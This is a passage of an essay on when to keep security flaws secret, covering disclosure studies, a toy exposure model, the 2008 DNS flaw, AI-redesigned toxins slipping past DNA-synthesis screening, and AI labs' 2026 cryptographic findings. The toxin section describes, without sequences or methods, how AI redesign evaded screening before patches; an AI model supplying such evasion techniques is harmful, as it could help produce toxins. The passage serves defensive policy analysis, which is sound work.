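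Publishing a flaw without a patch increased attacks by about 0.74 a day per computer, compared with keeping it secret. But this is an average of eight comparisons between periods. Three account for the whole increase, and the other five roughly cancel out. Controlling for differences between the flaws reduced the increase to about 0.11 a day. Attackers used only 44 of the 328 flaws, so a few popular ones could have strongly influenced either figure.

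The study also suggests that patches help attackers, presumably because attackers study them. The first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw was published without a patch, but only 16 days when the vendor released a patch at the same time. Both intervals were probably far shorter by 2026, when Mandiant reported that exploits came out before patches on average.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks on more targets but did not change the total number of attacks. The effect was stronger when people were reporting many other flaws, perhaps because defenders were busy. AI models now keep maintainers busy all year, so full disclosure may do more harm than it used to.

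#### Vendors

The main argument for publishing is that it makes vendors work faster. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using records from CERT, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, and from the security site SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. If that likelihood stayed constant over time, an average wait of 100 days would fall to about 40.

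The result may depend on how one analyses the data. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) fitted a new model to the same researchers' data and concluded that patches for privately reported flaws took 35% longer. That conclusion seems to reverse the model's actual result. In this kind of model, a positive number means a patch comes sooner, and the published output has a positive number for private reports on average. The blog's graph also shows vendors patching private reports faster. This may be because people tend to report the most serious flaws privately, and vendors fix those first.

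Vendors' speed is only part of the problem. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes research in which attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them in about nine of the 15 months studied, partly because some companies could not install patches in time.

A deadline can put pressure on vendors without immediately giving attackers the details. In an earlier theoretical model by Arora and two co-authors, the best policy was a limited period of secrecy, short enough to make vendors hurry, rather than permanent secrecy or instant publication.

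### How many operators a secret has to reach

The benefit of a secret warning depends heavily on how many operators hear it. A simple model, with inputs that are all invented, illustrates how.

Suppose an operator hears the warning on day s and needs h days to harden its systems, so that it finishes on day x = s + h. Attackers gain the capability at a random time, with an average wait of m days and the same chance on each day that remains. If they gain it before day x, the operator is exposed from then until day x. The expected number of exposed days is:

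x − m(1 − e^(−x/m))

Let h be 60 days. Let m be 180 days while the capability is secret and 90 days once it is public, because publication gives attackers ideas.

If the developer publishes at once, every operator has s = 0 and m = 90, and can expect about 16 days of exposure. If it instead briefs some operators and keeps the secret for 90 days, those operators have s = 0 and m = 180, and can expect about 9 days.

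Operators without a briefing start on day 90 and finish on day 150. The calculation of their exposure has two parts because m changes when the developer publishes. On average, attackers lack the capability for about 71 of the first 90 days and 27 of the next 60. That leaves these operators exposed for about 53 days, more than three times as long as if the developer had published immediately.

Secrecy reduces the average exposure only if the share of operators that get a briefing, p, is large enough:

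9p + 53(1 − p) < 16

This requires p to be more than about 83%. The result changes with the length of the secret and the effect of publication:

| Assumptions | Everyone, if published at once | Briefed operators | Other operators | Share the briefing must reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day secret; publication cuts m to 90 | 16 days | 9 days | 53 days | 83% |
| 30-day secret; publication cuts m to 90 | 16 days | 11 days | 25 days | 63% |
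| 90-day secret; publication cuts m to 10 | 50 days | 9 days | 73 days | 36% |

In the last row, the warning gives attackers nearly everything they need, so secrecy is worthwhile even if a confidential briefing reaches only a little over a third of operators. If publication had no effect on m, secrecy would never be better, because it would delay some operators without slowing attackers.

The model counts every operator equally, although an attack on a large bank would do more damage than one on a small shop. A developer could instead measure reach by the number of people served. The model also assumes that no recipient leaks the secret and that everyone starts work on the day they hear it. The Aurora case shows that the second assumption is optimistic.

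#### Fixes that install themselves

Briefing 83% of operators one by one would usually be impossible, and small operators would be the most likely to miss out. But for some flaws, a developer can pass the 83% threshold by telling only the software's vendor. If a browser's maker hears about a flaw, writes a fix and installs it automatically on a billion computers, their owners are as safe as if each had received a briefing and acted on it, even if they never learn about the flaw.

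The same secret can harm a water plant that must wait for a maintenance shutdown to install the fix, and no vendor can install a fix for a general capability. A developer should therefore estimate the reach of each part of its warning separately. It should often keep a browser flaw secret but publish its general advice.

### The DNS flaw of 2008

The computer-security researcher Dan Kaminsky handled a flaw this way in 2008. It affected the Domain Name System, or DNS, which turns a website's name into the numerical address computers use to find it. An attacker could trick a DNS server into storing a false address and then send a bank's customers to a fake site. The flaw was in the design of DNS, so products from many vendors had it.

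Kaminsky privately contacted Paul Vixie, a leading DNS engineer, and they brought in other experts and the main vendors. On 31 March, 16 people met at Microsoft's headquarters to agree on a fix. The group kept the secret until 8 July, when Microsoft, Cisco and many others released patches together. Operators outside the group could not prepare beforehand, but they could all start patching on the same day.

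The patch made it much harder for an attacker to forge a server's answers. Experts had recommended this kind of protection for years, so attackers who studied the patch could not easily tell what Kaminsky had found. He announced that the flaw was serious and urged everyone to install the patch. He also asked other researchers not to speculate about the details until he presented them on 6 August, which would have given operators 29 days to install the patch.

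Some experts suspected Kaminsky of exaggerating. He explained the flaw by phone to two of the sceptics, one of whom, Thomas Ptacek, worked at the security company Matasano. They then publicly vouched for him. But on 21 July another researcher published a good guess at the method, and Matasano posted a detailed explanation that it had prepared in advance. Matasano quickly withdrew the post, but others had already copied it, and working attack code was public within days.

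Operators therefore had 13 days instead of 29. Kaminsky ran a web page where visitors could test their DNS servers. By his count, 86% of the servers tested in the first few days were vulnerable, and by 24 July the figure had fallen to 52%. The visitors were not a random sample, and people who cared enough to test probably patched sooner than most. Even so, the early notice helped, because if the method had leaked before 8 July, everyone would have been vulnerable with no patch to install.

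### AI-redesigned toxins

In a more recent case, secrecy lasted much longer because the information would have stayed dangerous after the fix. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for the genes of a known toxin or dangerous virus. AI can redesign a protein so that its genetic sequence looks unfamiliar, which meant the software might miss it.

In 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two fellow scientists, Bruce Wittmann and David Baker, used AI to redesign the sequence of a known toxin and sent the results to four DNA-synthesis companies for screening. Almost all the potentially harmful sequences passed, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The scientists had prepared the test for a workshop that October, where an official from the US National Security Council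 who had read their paper advised them against distributing it.

According to *The Paraphrase Project*, a page on Horvitz's website, the researchers worked with four DNA-synthesis companies to test their screening methods and develop patches. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues call synthesis a key choke point because it is where a digital design becomes a physical molecule. Patching a few screening tools can therefore protect against harmful orders from customers all over the world, much as an automatic browser update protects people who never hear about the flaw.

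| | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| What the screening tools did | Missed thousands of redesigned variants | Caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences |
| What remained uncertain | Whether the proteins would work in reality | The same, and how to catch the other 3% |

The first result comes from Microsoft's summary of *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), and the second from Donlon, writing for the engineering site GlobalSpec. The sequences were computer predictions, so nobody knows how many would have produced a working toxin. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre welcomed the early discovery of the problem but expected that predicting which entirely new proteins might be dangerous would be harder.

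*Science* published the study on 2 October 2025, two years after the workshop. The team had already released its account of the process in December 2024. By then the companies had patches, but the sequences and some of the code could still have helped someone get past an unpatched screening tool.

The researchers therefore split the material into tiers by how dangerous it was. Everyone can read the paper. Anyone who wants the sensitive data has to apply to IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, which checks who they are and what they plan to do. Approved users sign an agreement not to pass the data on. The arrangement allows IBBIS to lower the restrictions later and provides for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

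An AI developer could use most of this arrangement for its test records. Other scientists could check the work without the developer publishing everything, and an outside body would decide who gets access. Getting access this way would be too slow for a utility that needs an answer within a week, so the instructions for operators should be in the public part.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

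Kaminsky and the Microsoft team could each prepare a fix in secret and then announce it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI described a problem that nobody can fix so quickly. While testing unreleased models, each company had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the encryption methods that internet security depends on. These weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so patching one product will not remove them.

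Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) did not name any algorithms. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. The findings are separate from Anthropic's published lattice results.

The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government first and consulted it about "what to disclose and when". They found the weaknesses "in recent months" but will not give exact dates, so outsiders cannot tell how long officials had known. The companies have also restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

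#### A week of mixed messages

Most people learned about the problem from a confusing series of announcements. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that rumours were already spreading in late November that AI was about to solve P versus NP. This is the mathematical question of whether a computer can quickly find every answer that it can quickly check. A practical method for finding such answers quickly would break much of today's encryption.

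On 2 December the NSA told the owners and suppliers of the most sensitive government systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, because of discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to it. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle publicly supported the call (Kelley, 2026, *NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

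The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". On the same day, a joint statement from the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. They may both be true, since a weakness can seriously threaten secrets that must last decades without putting bank accounts at immediate risk, but neither notice explained this.

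The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency also saw no immediate threat. Support from a second government made the claim somewhat more credible, though people without access still had to trust the agency.

Investors had to guess what the secret meant for them. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply, while shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve cryptography to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, and the companies behind the findings did not say whether they affect it. On the day of the companies' statement, Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance,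 but neither the companies nor the government had told the public this.

On 5 December officials tried to calm people. "Bank accounts are not being drained," a US official told Caputo and colleagues, adding that nobody needed to hoard food. The next day, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) said the companies' statement strongly suggested that no cryptographic disaster was imminent. If the companies and the government had published one agreed explanation on 2 December, they could have avoided much of the confusion without revealing anything more about the mathematics.

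#### What people could do anyway

Operators could start work without knowing the secret. The NSA published six steps, beginning with an inventory of the cryptography an organisation uses, according to R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026). A water utility could list every place where it uses encryption, such as its supplier's remote connection, and ask when each product will support the new standards. It could also require that support in its next purchase. DiMolfetta's *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later.

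The NSA also urged organisations to design systems that let them easily replace one algorithm with another. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls this agility a better measure of readiness than faith in any single algorithm. Such agility would be useful even if the new standards turned out to have weaknesses.

Waiting is risky because, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages. If they learn to break the encryption in 2030, they can read messages stored in 2026. Switching to better encryption later will not protect those messages, so every month of delay adds to what an attacker may eventually read.

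Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned, starting with critical systems. Operators can learn more about the urgency from this change than from the adjectives in official statements, because the companies know the secret and the work will cost them money. But a small utility should not automatically adopt the same date, because it depends on its suppliers, while an AI company can rewrite much of its own software.

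#### Whether the secret is worth keeping

The case for withholding the method is strong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an organisation needs two years to replace its cryptography. Attackers would take an average of three years to discover the weakness on their own, but only one if the companies published the method. By the formula above, publication would expose the organisation for about 414 days, compared with 197 if the companies announced only what it should do. The organisation starts work on the first day in both cases, so it gains very little from knowing the method.

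An organisation would gain more from knowing which algorithms are weak. If it has a thousand systems, it cannot replace them all at once, and without that information it may start with the wrong systems. But naming an algorithm would show attackers where to look. Whether to name the weak algorithms is probably the hardest decision in the case, and the answer should change as organisations complete the switch or as rivals catch up.

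The secret may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, and other laboratories are working on similar models. The companies acknowledge in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". Both companies used unreleased models, so groups with weaker ones may be some way behind, but outsiders cannot estimate the gap without the dates and methods that the companies withheld.

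The government also has mixed motives, because the NSA could spy more easily on countries that kept using weak encryption. It publicly urged a faster switch, and its British counterpart confirmed the danger, which suggests that defence was the priority. But outsiders cannot check whether officials asked the companies to withhold more than defence required.

### Rules for ending an embargo

Recipients should agree on how the secrecy will end before they hear the secret, because some will have reasons to prolong it once they know. Swire (2006), in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, distinguishes the effect of disclosure on security from its effect on competition. A developer may want to hide a method from rivals long after the point when publishing it would help defenders, and may sincerely describe this as caution.

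#### A fixed date

An embargo needs a written end date. A Traffic Light Protocol label does not provide one, and the Gold Eagle announcement gave no time limit. The date should depend on how long defenders need and how many of them have been briefed. In the illustration above, a secret kept for 30 days has to reach 63% of operators to be worthwhile, and one kept for 90 days has to reach 83%. A developer that can brief only a few operators should therefore keep the secret for a shorter time.

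Anyone who wants to extend the secrecy period should have to give a reason and a new end date. Someone other than the developer should approve the extension, ideally a representative of the operators who have not been briefed. Otherwise it is easy to keep adding a month because one vendor is late. The Spectre and Meltdown embargo grew from 90 days to about seven months and still ended in a leak.

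Setting a fixed date to publish the method for the cryptographic weaknesses could be dangerous, because many organisations may still be using the old algorithms. The companies and governments could instead set a date to review whether to keep it secret, and publish the outcome of that review. They might name the affected algorithms at the first review and release the mathematics only after most critical systems have switched.

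#### Events that end it sooner

Some events should end all or part of the secrecy before the date:

| Event | What to publish at once | What may stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| News leaks that the capability exists | The general warning and what to do | The method and any unpatched flaws |
| The method leaks | Every defence that works against it | Details that have not leaked and would help attackers |
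| A rival's model has the same capability | The capability and the shorter time left to prepare | Working attacks and flaws the rival has not found |
| Someone uses it in an attack | How to detect and block the attack | Information about victims |

A slow response to a leak can leave operators exposed for longer. Suppose the method in the illustration leaks to attackers on day 30 of the 90-day secrecy period. If the developer warns everyone that day, an operator that had no briefing can expect about 25 days of exposure. If the developer waits until day 90, that operator can expect about 66 days. The developer should write the public notice before the first briefing so that it can publish within hours of a leak.

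It is harder to tell when a rival has caught up, because companies test their models in different ways and may not publish the results. A government institute could run the same tests on each new model, including open-weight ones, and tell the developer when one passes. Independent researchers can also show that others have caught up. By the end of April 2026, they had reproduced many of Mythos's techniques with open-weight models, which left much less reason to keep those techniques from operators.

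#### An early public notice

The developer or a government can publish a notice on the first day of the embargo, telling operators what to do but not how the attack works. The notice gives attackers a hint. But if the hint cuts attackers' average wait only from 180 days to 150, every operator in the illustration can expect about 11 days of exposure. A completely secret warning would have to reach about 96% of operators to do better.

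The notice should state who has checked the claim, which systems to protect first, when the danger is likely to become serious, and when the next update will come. If an answer would reveal the method, the notice should state that the authorities are withholding it, so that people do not take the omission as reassurance. Every agency and company involved should use the same text. A water utility's security manager could then take the one-page notice to the board, ask for money to secure the supplier's remote connection, and start the work before anyone has explained the attack.
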